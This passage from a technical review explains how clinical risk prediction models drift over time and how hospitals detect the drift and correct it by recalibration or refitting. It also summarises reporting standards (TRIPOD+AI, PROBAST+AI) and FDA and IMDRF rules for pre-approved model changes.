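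| Detector | False alarms before the change | Abrupt change: detected | Delay (cases) | Local change: detected | Delay (cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% | 77 | 96.2% | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% | 27 | 99.1% | 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0% | 60 | 52.5% | 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8% | 405 | 22.0% | 2,050 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4% | 1 | 0.4% | 70 |

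Every detector stopped at its first alarm, so one that raised a false alarm could not go on to raise a correct one. ADWIN had fewer false alarms than PITMonitor and was much faster, but it has no guarantee for monitoring without an end date. The settings also matter a great deal. Franck and colleagues point out that the Page–Hinkley test is a CUSUM chart under another name, but with its default limit it almost always raised a false alarm.

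Analysts can also restrict alarms to harmful changes. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) raises an alarm only if there is strong evidence that the model's average error since deployment exceeds its normal level by more than a set tolerance. A long good period can hide a recent decline in this average. If the error rate is 10% for two years and then doubles, the average takes another six months to reach 12%.

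### Outcomes that arrive late

All methods that use outcomes can detect a change only after those outcomes are known. If a model predicts death within a year and a chart needs ten months of patients to detect a change, the alarm comes almost two years after the change began. Monitoring deaths within 30 days could give an earlier warning, but only of changes that affect early deaths.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes a method that estimates calibration without outcomes. The method fits a regression model that relates calibration to summaries of the patient data, such as the average predicted risk, and then uses it to estimate calibration for new patients. This can work only while that relation lasts. If a new treatment changes the outcomes but not the recorded patient data, the estimate will not change.

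### When treatment prevents the predicted event

When doctors act on a model's predictions, correct predictions can look wrong. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 40% risk of septic shock under standard care. Doctors treat half of them early, which halves those patients' risk. The observed rate is then 30%, and the model appears to overstate the risk by a third. If the hospital lowered the predictions to 30%, doctors might stop treating patients who need it. Treatment can also hide real drift. If the risk under standard care rose to 53% while the model still predicted 40%, the same treatment would bring the observed rate down to about 40%, and the model would appear to be calibrated.

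Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, examined ways around this problem. The simplest is to monitor only the patients who received standard care. Most of these patients have a low predicted risk, so the model's AUROC or overall error rate among them can be misleading. The model's calibration at each level of predicted risk is still informative if treatment depends only on the prediction, or on other recorded facts that the analyst takes into account.

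Doctors may also respond to signs that nobody records. If they treat the patients who look sickest, untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% might have a real risk of only 30%. Feng and colleagues show that monitoring can still detect a change if this gap stays the same over time. But the gap may shift if doctors come to trust the model more or less.

In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody else. This greatly delayed detection when the drift mainly affected high-risk patients, because few untreated ones were left to monitor. It made little difference when the drift also affected low-risk patients.

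A second remedy is to weight each untreated patient by one divided by the probability of not being treated. If only 5% of similar patients go untreated, each untreated patient counts 20 times. The hospital has to estimate these probabilities while doctors' habits are changing, and very large weights can cause false alarms.

The most direct remedy is to withhold predictions from randomly chosen patients where this is ethical. These patients lose any benefit the model offers, and the monitoring is slow. If the German hospital withheld its sepsis predictions from 10% of patients, it would observe fewer than two cases a month among them. Detecting a 20% fall in risk would then take more than eight years.

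Feng and colleagues also monitored models that were continually retrained on stable data, with the false-alarm rate set to 10%. Ridge logistic regression raised alarms in about 10% of runs and boosted trees in 19%, even though the researchers had recalibrated each new version of the trees. The trees were still slightly miscalibrated, so their alarms were not entirely false. However, the comparison favoured the linear model because the researchers had used a logistic regression to generate the artificial outcomes.

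### Decision curves and the German hospitals

Decision curve analysis shows whether miscalibration leads to worse decisions. It plots a model's net benefit (correct alerts minus false ones weighted by t/(1−t)) against the alarm threshold t. The graph has two reference lines, one for alerting no one, which has a net benefit of zero, and one for alerting everyone. If π is the event rate, the second line is

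$$\text{Net benefit of alerting everyone}=\pi-(1-\pi)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

A model is useful at thresholds where its curve lies above both lines. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, an evaluation on live hospital data, found that models for sepsis and acute kidney injury were useful at thresholds below 90%, and that a model for delirium (sudden confusion) was useful below 70%.

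*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* applied this analysis to the same three conditions over several years. The researchers trained transformers on older records from two German hospitals and tested them on stays from 2018 to 2021 at one hospital and 2019 to 2021 at the other. They simulated deployment on past data, so alerts from these models could not have affected the outcomes.

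The AUROC did not change significantly for any condition at either hospital. At the community hospital, it was 0.963 for sepsis in 2018 and 0.956 in 2021. Calibration shifted there for sepsis and delirium, mainly among patients with high predicted risks, but not for kidney injury. At the other hospital, a heart and diabetes centre, calibration shifted only for sepsis, and only slightly. The researchers suspect that changes in coding caused the shifts, because they identified sepsis and delirium from diagnosis codes and kidney injury from laboratory results.

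Decision curve analysis found no significant loss of net benefit at the relevant thresholds, but that does not rule out a loss. At the community hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis stayed at about 1.7%. The rise began before the pandemic, and the researchers link it to the growing amount of data in each patient's record.

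The alarm threshold was 2.67%, at which one correct alert is worth about 36 false ones. Suppose the model caught 90% of sepsis cases in both years, which is an assumption. For every 1,000 patients, the results would be:

| Year | Correct alerts | False alerts | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 15.0 | 104 | 12.2 |
| 2021 | 14.9 | 157 | 10.6 |
| Alerting everyone (2018) | 16.7 | 983 | −10.3 |

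The model would still be far better than alerting everyone or no one, but its net benefit would have fallen by about 13%. With only about 200 sepsis cases a year, a statistical test could easily miss a loss of that size. Whether the loss matters depends on the threshold, since nurses who already receive too many alerts might not accept 36 false alerts for each correct one.

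## Recalibrating and refitting a drifted model

Once monitoring shows that a model has drifted, its owners must decide how much of it to change. They can shift all the predictions up or down together, rescale them or adjust them along a curve, re-estimate the whole formula, or add new inputs. Larger changes can correct more kinds of error but require a larger number of recent cases with known outcomes.

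### Changing the intercept

The smallest repair adds the same number, a, to every patient's log-odds:

$$\text{new log-odds}=a+\text{old log-odds}$$

The analyst estimates the intercept a by fitting a logistic regression to recent patients, with the coefficient of the old log-odds fixed at 1. The average updated prediction then equals the event rate among those patients. This fully corrects label shift, because label shift makes every patient's odds wrong by the same factor.

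*A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a very large correction. A model for recognising slow-growing prostate cancers was developed in patients of whom 20% had such a cancer, then tested in 278 men from a screening programme, of whom 49% did. The calibration intercept was 2.58, so the model's odds were too low by a factor of about 13, and a predicted probability of 10% should have been 59%. The calibration slope was 1.01, so it needed no correction. The two groups differed in how doctors had found the cancers, but the same correction applies to changes over time.

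Estimating the single number a takes little data. If the event is uncommon, the standard error of a is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events, so 100 events are enough to estimate a to within about 0.2, which is about 20% in the odds.

Changing the intercept can't correct predictions that are too high for some patients and too low for others. *Against reflexive recalibration* cites two dementia models that still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones after researchers refitted the intercept.

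Correcting the average can even make some predictions worse. In the earlier example of a regression without an interaction between diabetes and heart failure, the change in case mix left the average prediction at 5.9%, above the true rate of 5.4%. Correcting this multiplies all odds by about 0.9. That lowers the prediction from 1.1% to 1.0% for patients with neither condition, whose true risk is 2%, and from 19.1% to 17.5% for patients with both, whose true risk is 20%.

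### Changing the intercept and the slope

The next repair also multiplies the old log-odds by a slope, b:

$$\text{new log-odds}=a+b\times\text{old log-odds}$$

With a = −0.5 and b = 0.8, the results are:

| Old prediction | Old log-odds | New log-odds | New prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1.386 | 0.609 | 65% |
| 30% | −0.847 | −1.178 | 24% |
| 5% | −2.944 | −2.856 | 5.4% |

Predictions above about 7.6% fall and those below it rise. In a logistic regression, the slope multiplies every coefficient by the same factor, so it can correct predictions that are too extreme or too moderate, but it can't correct for a change in the importance of one input relative to another.

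The slope is harder to estimate if the model barely separates patients. With 100 events, the analyst can estimate it to within about 0.2 if the old model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, but only to within about 0.5 if the standard deviation is 0.4.

The formula requires the intercept estimated together with the slope. Studies often report an intercept estimated with the slope fixed at 1, and the two intercepts can differ greatly. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* tried both methods on a model of fertility treatment. Adjusting only the intercept added about 0.01 to the log-odds. Estimating both gave a slope of about 0.745 and an intercept of about −0.45, which changed a predicted 30% to 25%. Combining this slope with the intercept of 0.01 would have given 35%, raising the prediction when it should have been lowered.

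### Bending the curve

Isotonic regression replaces the straight line with a curve that never falls. The analyst sorts recent patients by predicted risk, and wherever a group with higher predictions had a lower event rate than the group below it, the method merges the two. Suppose four equally large groups have predictions of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% and observed rates of 4%, 12%, 10% and 30%. The method merges the middle two groups and gives them a new prediction of 11%. The other two get their observed rates of 4% and 30%.

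This can correct errors that change direction more than once. In the diabetes example, it could turn predictions of 1.1%, 4.9% and 19.1% into the true risks of 2%, 4% and 20%, because the old predictions are already in the right order.

Each step of an isotonic regression curve needs enough patients of its own. The observed rate among 100 patients with a 10% risk has a standard error of three percentage points, so a curve with ten such steps would need 1,000 patients to reach even that precision. The method also doesn't define the curve outside the range of predictions in the recent data, where programs usually extend it as a flat line.

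A spline gives a smoother curve with fewer parameters to estimate. *The simple multivariable model for predicting liver fibrosis in Vietnamese male adults* used a spline to correct a model's old log-odds without changing the model's inputs.

### Why a curve cannot restore a lost ranking

All these repairs apply one curve to the old prediction. If the curve never falls, patient A can't end up with a lower prediction than patient B when A's old prediction was higher. Suppose the old model gives A a 20% risk and B a 10% risk, and a new treatment reduces A's true risk to 5% while B's remains 10%. If there are equal numbers of patients like A and B, the best curve that never falls gives them all 7.5%. The average is correct, but the prediction is too high for A and too low for B. A falling curve could correct this pair, but it would reverse the order of everyone else.

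The fertility model is a real example of this. The original coefficient for male infertility was −0.101, so of two otherwise identical couples, the one with male infertility had the lower predicted chance of a birth. Changing the intercept and slope changed the coefficient to −0.075 but kept the couples in the same order. Refitting changed it to 0.051, which reversed the order. Coefficients this close to zero can change sign by chance, so the reversal does not necessarily mean that the relation between male infertility and birth had changed.

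### Refitting the model and adding inputs

Refitting estimates every coefficient again, or builds new trees, so it can correct changes in the ranking, but it needs much more data than recalibration. With few events, a refitted model fits chance patterns in the recent patients and can be less accurate than the old one. When Vergouwe and colleagues refitted the seven coefficients of the prostate model, a step they call model revision, the expected calibration slope on new patients was 0.86 using all 278 men and 0.76 using only the first 100.

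Refitting with the same inputs can't recover information that nobody recorded, such as which patients of the same age are frail. Adding a measure of frailty could help if it is available for enough patients. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites QRISK, a British cardiovascular risk score that its developers update every year and have also extended with new inputs.

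A new input is often missing from old records, so an analyst may have a large old dataset without it and a small new one with it. Nieboer, Vergouwe and Ankerst (2016), in *Improving prediction models with new markers*, found that re-estimating many coefficients on the small dataset led to overfitting. Changing fewer coefficients or shrinking them afterwards reduced the overfitting. Combining the two datasets and filling in the missing input statistically worked well in all their scenarios. If the relation between inputs and outcome has changed over time, however, combining the datasets also brings the old relation back into the model.

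### Choosing a repair by testing

*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, summarises the usual advice: recalibrate if the new data differ little from the old, and consider re-estimating coefficients if they differ more. Vergouwe and colleagues turned this into a series of tests for logistic regression. The analyst fits each repair to the recent data and compares the refitted model with simpler ones, using

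$$G=2\left(\ell_{\text{refitted}}-\ell_{\text{simpler}}\right)$$

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, which is higher when a model fits the outcomes better. For a model with p coefficients besides the intercept, the steps are:

1. Compare refitting with the original model, using p + 1 degrees of freedom (the number of extra quantities that refitting estimates). If the difference is not significant, keep the original.
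2. Otherwise, compare refitting with a new intercept alone, using p degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, change only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare refitting with a new intercept and slope, using p − 1 degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, use the new intercept and slope. If it is significant, refit the model.

For the prostate model, G was 326 at step 1 and 7.3 at step 2 (P = 0.40), so the procedure selected the new intercept. Testing each repair separately against the original model would have made all three look justified, because even the refitted model's improvement comes mostly from the intercept.

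A test can significantly favour refitting even when refitting is of little use. Vergouwe and colleagues also tested a model of serious infections in children with fever on 2,019 later patients at the same hospital. All three tests favoured refitting (P = 0.001), but the original model had a calibration intercept of −0.18 and a slope of 0.96, and refitting raised the AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.77. In simulations where the model needed no change, the procedure still selected a change in 7% or 8% of cases with five events per coefficient, and in 5% or 6% with 20.

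These tests need a fixed number of coefficients, which a random forest or a set of boosted trees does not have. A method by Davis and colleagues instead compares the predictive performance of possible repairs on recent data. The method chooses the simplest repair that performs statistically indistinguishably from the more complex ones, according to *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021). It tended to recommend larger repairs when calibration had deteriorated more or when more recent data were available.

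In a conference presentation, Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019) compared this method with never updating and with refitting every year. The method mostly recommended occasional recalibration and produced better calibrated predictions than either alternative. In *Implementation of a dynamic model*, Tanner (2024) found that two rule-based updating procedures also improved a model of five-year survival with cystic fibrosis. Over ten years, calibration and discrimination were better overall than without updates.

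### Recalibrating as outcomes arrive

Online recalibration changes the curve slightly after each outcome. If z is the model's old log-odds and q is the currently recalibrated probability, the simplest version updates the intercept and slope by

$$a\leftarrow a+\eta(y-q),\qquad b\leftarrow b+\eta(y-q)z$$

where η is the step size and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the model is uncorrected (a = 0 and b = 1), the predicted risk is 10% and η is 0.01. An event raises a by 0.009, and no event lowers it by 0.001. If the prediction is correct, these changes cancel out on average. A larger step follows real drift faster but also makes the curve fluctuate more by chance.

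Davis and colleagues' monitoring system for hospital models uses such a curve, and when it detects drift, it tests possible repairs to choose one. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) evaluated the whole system in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, using 1.74 million operations in US veterans' hospitals. They trained random forests on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, and monitored the models from 2014 to 2023. The system could change the intercept, change both intercept and slope, fit a flexible curve or leave the model unchanged, but it could not refit the forest.

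Over those ten years, the system recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Some of the early changes may have corrected errors present from the start. For example, the pneumonia model already predicted about 8% too many cases on test patients from 2013, and the system first recalibrated it in 2014.

Recalibration affected overall performance more than it affected the differences between men and women or between Black and White patients. It reduced some of these differences and increased others. One reason could be that a single curve mainly fits the largest group, and men made up 91% of the patients. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for everyone, while the true risk has fallen to 8% for men and remains 10% for women. If 90% of patients are men, an overall correction gives everyone 8.2%, which corrects the average but makes the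 predictions for women, which were correct before, too low.

### A recent warning from surgery

Comparing inputs may not reveal that a model needs recalibration. Zhan, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, trained boosted trees on 650 patients at a hospital in Nanjing and set aside 278 others from the same period for testing. They then applied the model unchanged to 152 patients who had surgery there in the following five months.

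| Measure | Test patients from the same period | Later patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.905 | 0.881 |
| Brier score | 0.129 | 0.192 |
| Calibration slope | 1.05 | 0.58 |
| Calibration intercept | −0.03 | −1.23 |
| Correctly unflagged, among patients without such thirst | 81% | 57% |

None of the model's six inputs differed significantly between the periods, and neither did the share of patients with moderate or severe thirst. But with only 152 patients in the later period, these tests could easily miss a moderate change. The share of patients who received esmolol, a drug that slows the heart, would have had to change by about eight percentage points for the difference to be significant. These tests also cannot detect concept shift.

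The slope of 0.58 had a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.79, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why the predictions were too extreme. Ordinary overfitting is also an unlikely explanation, since the slope was close to 1 on unseen patients from the training period.

The study does not specify whether Zhan and colleagues estimated the intercept together with the slope. If they did, the formula reduces a predicted 80% to about 40%. If they fixed the slope at 1, the intercept alone reduces 80% to about 54%, and correcting the slope as well would require a different intercept. A nurse who wants to act at a true risk of 50% would set the threshold on the old predictions at about 89% in the first case and about 77% in the second. Anyone recalibrating this model should re-estimate the intercept and slope from patient records instead of taking them from the paper.

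Zhan and colleagues did not report results for a recalibrated version, because they would have had to fit and test it on the same 152 patients. A correction fitted this way always has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 on its own data, even if it would not work for other patients. They also did not report how a logistic regression performed on the later patients, so the study does not show that boosted trees drifted more than a linear model would have.

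### Recent data or more data

Recent patients resemble future ones more closely, but there are fewer of them. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, studied this trade-off with a logistic regression for death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted it to 2,853 patients from 2007–2009 and then repaired it after every quarter from 2010 to 2015. An average quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths, and refitting required 15 numbers, or about four deaths for each. The following results cover all the later quarters:

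| Repair every quarter | Data for each repair | Brier score | AUROC | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | Latest quarter | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | Latest quarter | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Chosen by Vergouwe's tests | Latest quarter | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Refitting | Latest quarter | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |
| Refitting | Latest 4 quarters | 0.114 | 0.594 | 0.53 |
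| Refitting | Latest 8 quarters | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

Refitting on a single quarter severely worsened the calibration slope, and refitting needed eight quarters of data to match the Brier score that recalibration achieved with one. Recalibration does well here because it keeps the ranking formula fitted to many earlier patients and estimates only the intercept and slope from the few recent ones.

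The tests did not prevent the overfitting. They led to refitting in five of the 24 quarters, and a badly refitted model stayed in use until a later test led to its replacement. Each test also limits the chance of a false alarm only for a single decision, so the chance of at least one unnecessary change grows over the 24 quarters.

The example is limited because the model ranked patients poorly and its errors were mostly in the average prediction. Mortality fell from 17.8% in the training period to 13.2% afterwards. Predicting 13.2% for every later patient would have given a Brier score of about 0.115, which is better than the unrepaired model's. Refitting might help more where the ranking has deteriorated.

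Schnellinger and colleagues also updated the model with more recent data than they would have had in practice. They used one quarter's patients to update it and the next quarter's to test it, but the latest complete data would normally have been at least a year old.

A simple calculation shows what determines the best window. Suppose a coefficient moves by δ every quarter, and an estimate from one quarter's data has variance v. If the analyst averages the estimates from the latest w quarters and uses the result in the next quarter, the expected squared error is

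$$\left(\frac{\delta(w+1)}{2}\right)^2+\frac{v}{w}$$

The first term comes from using old data, and the second from having too little data. For δ = 0.02 and v = 0.09, the errors are:

| Window | Error from old data | Error from noise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 quarter | 0.0004 | 0.0900 | 0.090 |
| 4 quarters | 0.0025 | 0.0225 | 0.025 |
| 7 quarters | 0.0064 | 0.0129 | 0.019 |
| 12 quarters | 0.0169 | 0.0075 | 0.024 |
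| 24 quarters | 0.0625 | 0.0038 | 0.066 |

The best window shrinks from about seven quarters to four or five if the coefficient moves twice as fast or if the hospital has four times as many patients. A flexible model usually has noisier estimates than a linear one, so it needs a longer window, as in the calculation by Capponi and colleagues.

The calculation assumes steady change. After an abrupt change, older data may be misleading, however much there is. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance*, cite a hospital where a new records system in 2008 coincided with a sudden drop in the AUROC of models predicting death. Guo and colleagues report that refitting on the previous year's data protected against this drop, as did having clinical experts group the inputs by meaning, so that old and new codes for the same measurement counted as one input.

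Refitting on recent data can also make a model less accurate if doctors acted on earlier predictions and prevented some of the predicted deaths. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) describes simulations by Akhil Vaid and colleagues with data from 130,000 critical-care admissions, in which retraining a model that predicts death reduced its specificity (the share of survivors it doesn't flag) by 9% to 39%. Guo and colleagues cite another simulation, in which refitting on all available data protected better against this feedback than refitting on recent data alone.

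### When the ranking deteriorates

Guo and colleagues looked for clinical studies that had tried to repair the effects of temporal shift, and found 15. Calibration had deteriorated in all 11 studies that measured it, and discrimination had deteriorated in three of the 12 that measured it. These counts can't be used to estimate how often models drift, because researchers are more likely to try a repair after noticing a problem.

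Every recalibration method in the review improved calibration, but these methods often left discrimination unchanged. Refitting also improved calibration in five studies, but often no more than recalibration did. The evidence is mostly about linear models. Of the 15 studies, some of which used several types of model, 13 used logistic regression, four used random forests, two used neural networks and one used gradient boosting.

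The three studies with worse discrimination all used data from the same hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The nine that reported no clear deterioration used data from several hospitals. A change at one hospital, such as a new records system, can affect all of its patients at once but only a fraction of the patients in a multicentre study.

In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and others from the review then used intensive-care records from the Boston hospital to train neural networks to predict death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator. For each task, they compared networks trained on patients from 2008–2010 with networks trained on patients from 2017–2019, testing both on other patients from 2017–2019. The largest drop in AUROC was 0.090, for sepsis.

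Adding training patients from 2011–2016 raised the AUROC by up to 0.049. The improvement can't be attributed to recency alone, because the training sets also became much larger, growing for sepsis from about 3,800 patients to about 12,100. Still, a sepsis network trained on about 5,000 patients from 2017–2019 had a higher AUROC than the 2008–2016 network, with less than half as much training data. Across the four tasks, networks trained on 2008–2016 data had AUROCs up to 0.071 lower than those trained on 2017–2019 data, although for death and ventilation they were sometimes as good or better. No hospital could have used the newest networks during 2017–2019, because they were trained on outcomes from that period.

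A higher AUROC did not guarantee better alarms. The table shows the expected sepsis results for 100 patients from 2017–2019, of whom 11 develop sepsis, with the alarm set at a predicted risk of 10%:

| Training years | Missed cases | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–2010 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 3 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

The network trained on 2008–2016 data had a slightly higher net benefit than the one trained on 2017–2019 data, because at this threshold finding one more case outweighs six more false alarms.

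### Training for patterns that last

The experiment also tested methods meant to prevent drift rather than repair it. Invariance-seeking training divides the old data into periods and rewards a network for learning patterns that hold in all of them. Invariant risk minimization looks for an internal representation of the patients that makes the same final classifier best in every period. Other methods make the representations or predictions from different periods statistically similar. Group distributionally robust optimization instead gives more weight to the period with the largest errors.

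Some of the networks also received data from up to 1,500 patients from 2017–2019, without their outcomes, so that they could match the old data to the new. Neither approach did better overall than ordinary training on the same years, though some versions were slightly better and others slightly worse. Tuning tended to make the extra objective so weak that it hardly affected training, and strengthening it did not help.

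Matching the periods can remove useful information. If sepsis becomes half as common, for example, the later data should contain fewer patients who look high-risk. A method that forces both periods to have the same distribution of representations hides this difference. A pattern that held from 2008 to 2016 may also fail in 2017, for instance because of a new treatment.

The experiment tested only neural networks, so it does not show whether a linear model would have lost less accuracy or gained more from later data. These methods are designed to find relations that stay the same, whereas the time-aware models tested on TabReD are designed to learn how relations change.

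### What recalibration does to the gap between linear and flexible models

Recalibrating two models can remove a difference in their overall calibration, but not in how well they rank patients. The calibration of the kidney-injury models in veterans' hospitals diverged over time, so recalibrating the regressions could remove much of the random forest's later advantage. In British heart surgery, almost all of the boosted trees' lead over logistic regression came from measures other than calibration, and changing the intercept and slope of both models would not change the gap in AUROC.

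Davis and colleagues compared updating strategies and found that logistic regression, lasso regression, random forests and neural networks also differed in when they needed updating and how extensively. A hospital that recalibrates regularly should therefore care more about which model ranks patients best and how much work each update takes than about which model's probabilities drift fastest.

Even after recalibration, two models with equally good calibration curves can give the same patient very different predictions. Suppose a linear model without an interaction predicts a 5% risk for two equally large groups whose true risks are 2% and 8%. The model is calibrated because the average risk across the two groups is 5%, but recalibration can't separate them because it adjusts equal predictions equally. A flexible model that has learned the interaction can predict 2% and 8%, which is also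 calibrated and lets doctors identify the patients at higher risk.

If the interaction later disappears and both groups have a true risk of 5%, the flexible model will wrongly predict different risks for them. Recalibration can reduce this error by lowering the slope, but this also shrinks the effects of age, kidney function and every other input that still matters. Adjusting a single slope therefore can't fully correct a flexible model for the outdated fine patterns that Hand warned about.

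An analyst could avoid this by building the model in two parts, as Gayler suggested, with a linear score L and a tree-based correction T. Recent data could then determine a separate multiplier for each part:

$$\text{new log-odds}=a+b_1L+b_2T$$

If the fine patterns had stopped predicting the outcome, b₂ would fall towards zero while b₁ could stay near 1. Estimating only three numbers should take far less data than refitting the trees. It could also change how patients are ranked, unlike a single curve applied to the combined prediction. However, it would scale all the fine patterns by the same b₂, so the analyst would still have to refit the trees if some patterns had failed and others had become stronger.

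## Standards for clinical prediction models

Anyone who recalibrates or refits a clinical model has to convince other people that the new version works. Medical journals use reporting guidelines, which list what researchers should disclose about a model. Reviewers use tools for judging bias to help them decide whether to believe a study's reported accuracy. Regulators make the only legally binding decisions, which are whether a company may sell a model as a medical device and how it may change the model afterwards.

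### What researchers should report

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out a checklist of 27 items for papers that develop or test a clinical prediction model. It replaces a 2015 checklist that mainly concerned regression. These items have the most to do with changing data:

| Item | What authors should report | Type of paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5b | Start and end dates of data collection and, if relevant, the end of follow-up | All |
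| 12e | Every measure of performance, such as discrimination or calibration, and the reason for using it | All |
| 12f and 24 | Any updating, such as recalibration, with the updated model and its performance | Tests of a model |
| 15 | How they chose any thresholds | New models |
| 16 | Differences between the training and test data in setting, eligibility, outcome and inputs | All |
| 20c | How the distribution of important inputs and outcomes compares with the training data | Tests of a model |

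Collins and colleagues describe these items as minimum reporting recommendations and do not prescribe how to build or test a model. No item requires a test on later patients. Readers can tell from the reported dates whether the test data came after the training data, but researchers who split their patients at random can still complete the whole checklist. The checklist does not require researchers to measure calibration either. Those who measured only the AUROC comply with item 12e if they name it and explain why they used it.

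Readers may also need more than the name of a measure. For example, the calibration intercept in the Nanjing study of thirst after surgery is ambiguous. If the researchers had recalibrated the model, following item 24 would have solved the problem, because authors should then report the updated model.

### What reviewers should judge

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for judging studies of clinical prediction models, 16 about how researchers built the model and 18 about how they tested it. The two parts are separate because researchers may do one well and the other badly. Reviewers use their answers to rate four areas: the patients and data sources, the inputs, the outcome, and the analysis.

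The questions about testing include whether the researchers relied only on the model's performance on its training data, and whether information leaked between the training and test data. Reviewers also judge whether the researchers measured performance appropriately, for example by calibration, discrimination and net benefit.

None of the 34 questions is about whether the test patients came after the training patients. Reviewers can raise drift when judging whether the patients are representative, or when rating applicability, which is how well the study matches the model's intended use, but they don't have to. If a model has had no external test, Moons and colleagues let reviewers change a high risk of bias to a low one, provided that the researchers developed the model on a large dataset, used internal validation such as cross-validation, and did well in the other three areas. A model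 can therefore be rated at low risk of bias before anyone has tested it on later patients.

The definitions in both documents call for training and test data with no patients in common, so returning patients are a problem. Reporting results separately for new and returning patients would satisfy these definitions without excluding anyone.

Reviewers should also answer the questions about model building when a model has been updated. Moons and colleagues give the example of a model with new inputs, and they do not mention recalibration. They compare building a model to manufacturing a drug, which happens once and can be followed by any number of tests. The comparison does not fit a model that its owners recalibrate every year, because the model tested last year was slightly different.

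### The same rules for linear and flexible models

TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI both apply to regression and machine learning. Moons and colleagues call a strict distinction between them a "false dichotomy", although a supplement to PROBAST+AI describes some differences in how reviewers should score them. A few TRIPOD+AI items call for different answers depending on the type of model. For example, authors should explain how they tuned the model's settings and provide a formula, code or another way to obtain predictions, since a flexible model can rarely be written as a simple equation.

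Neither document requires stricter testing on later data for flexible models than for linear ones. The hospital studies would not justify such a requirement, because their flexible models did not consistently drift faster.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, and not every mortality model does. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the agency's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support still separates device software from other software. The FDA considers, among other factors, how far a health professional can independently evaluate the output. The form of the model might therefore matter, because a doctor can check a logistic regression with ten inputs by hand but not hundreds of boosted trees.

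A company may need new authorization from the FDA before it changes a device. It can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device, and once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the changes in it without applying again. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers the three main routes to the American market: 510(k), for devices similar to one already on sale; De Novo, for new types of device with low or moderate risk; and premarket approval, for the riskiest devices.

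The plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the company intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will develop, test and introduce each change. The FDA's 2024 edition divides this part into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the company will reduce the risks.

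These are recommendations, and a company can propose another approach that satisfies the law. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) writes that the most noteworthy change from the draft is the 2024 edition's broader title, which refers to AI instead of machine learning. The FDA defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. On a plain reading, this includes software that runs a logistic regression. However, Moons and colleagues note that medical researchers commonly use "AI" for methods other than regression.

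If the plan does not include a change, the ordinary rules apply, and the company must determine whether the change needs a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) mentions that the current guidance has a flowchart for such decisions.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of regulators from several countries, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* in 2026. Under these principles, a plan can contain only changes within the device's original intended use. For example, a company whose model is intended for adults could not use a plan to extend it to children. Revising the plan will probably also require new authorization, although some countries may allow minor revisions without it.

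IMDRF also expects the company to set its acceptance criteria in advance. They should be "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful", and the company must not introduce an update that fails them. IMDRF's principles are not binding, and some countries may not accept change control plans at all. A company could therefore be able to recalibrate its model in the United States without a new review but need one for the same change elsewhere.

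### A mortality model recalibrated every year

Suppose a company sells a boosted-trees model that predicts death within 30 days of admission, and the FDA regulates it as a device. The hospitals that use it admit 10,000 patients in 2026. The model predicts 600 deaths, and 500 occur. The company wants to re-estimate the calibration intercept and slope every year and leave the trees unchanged.

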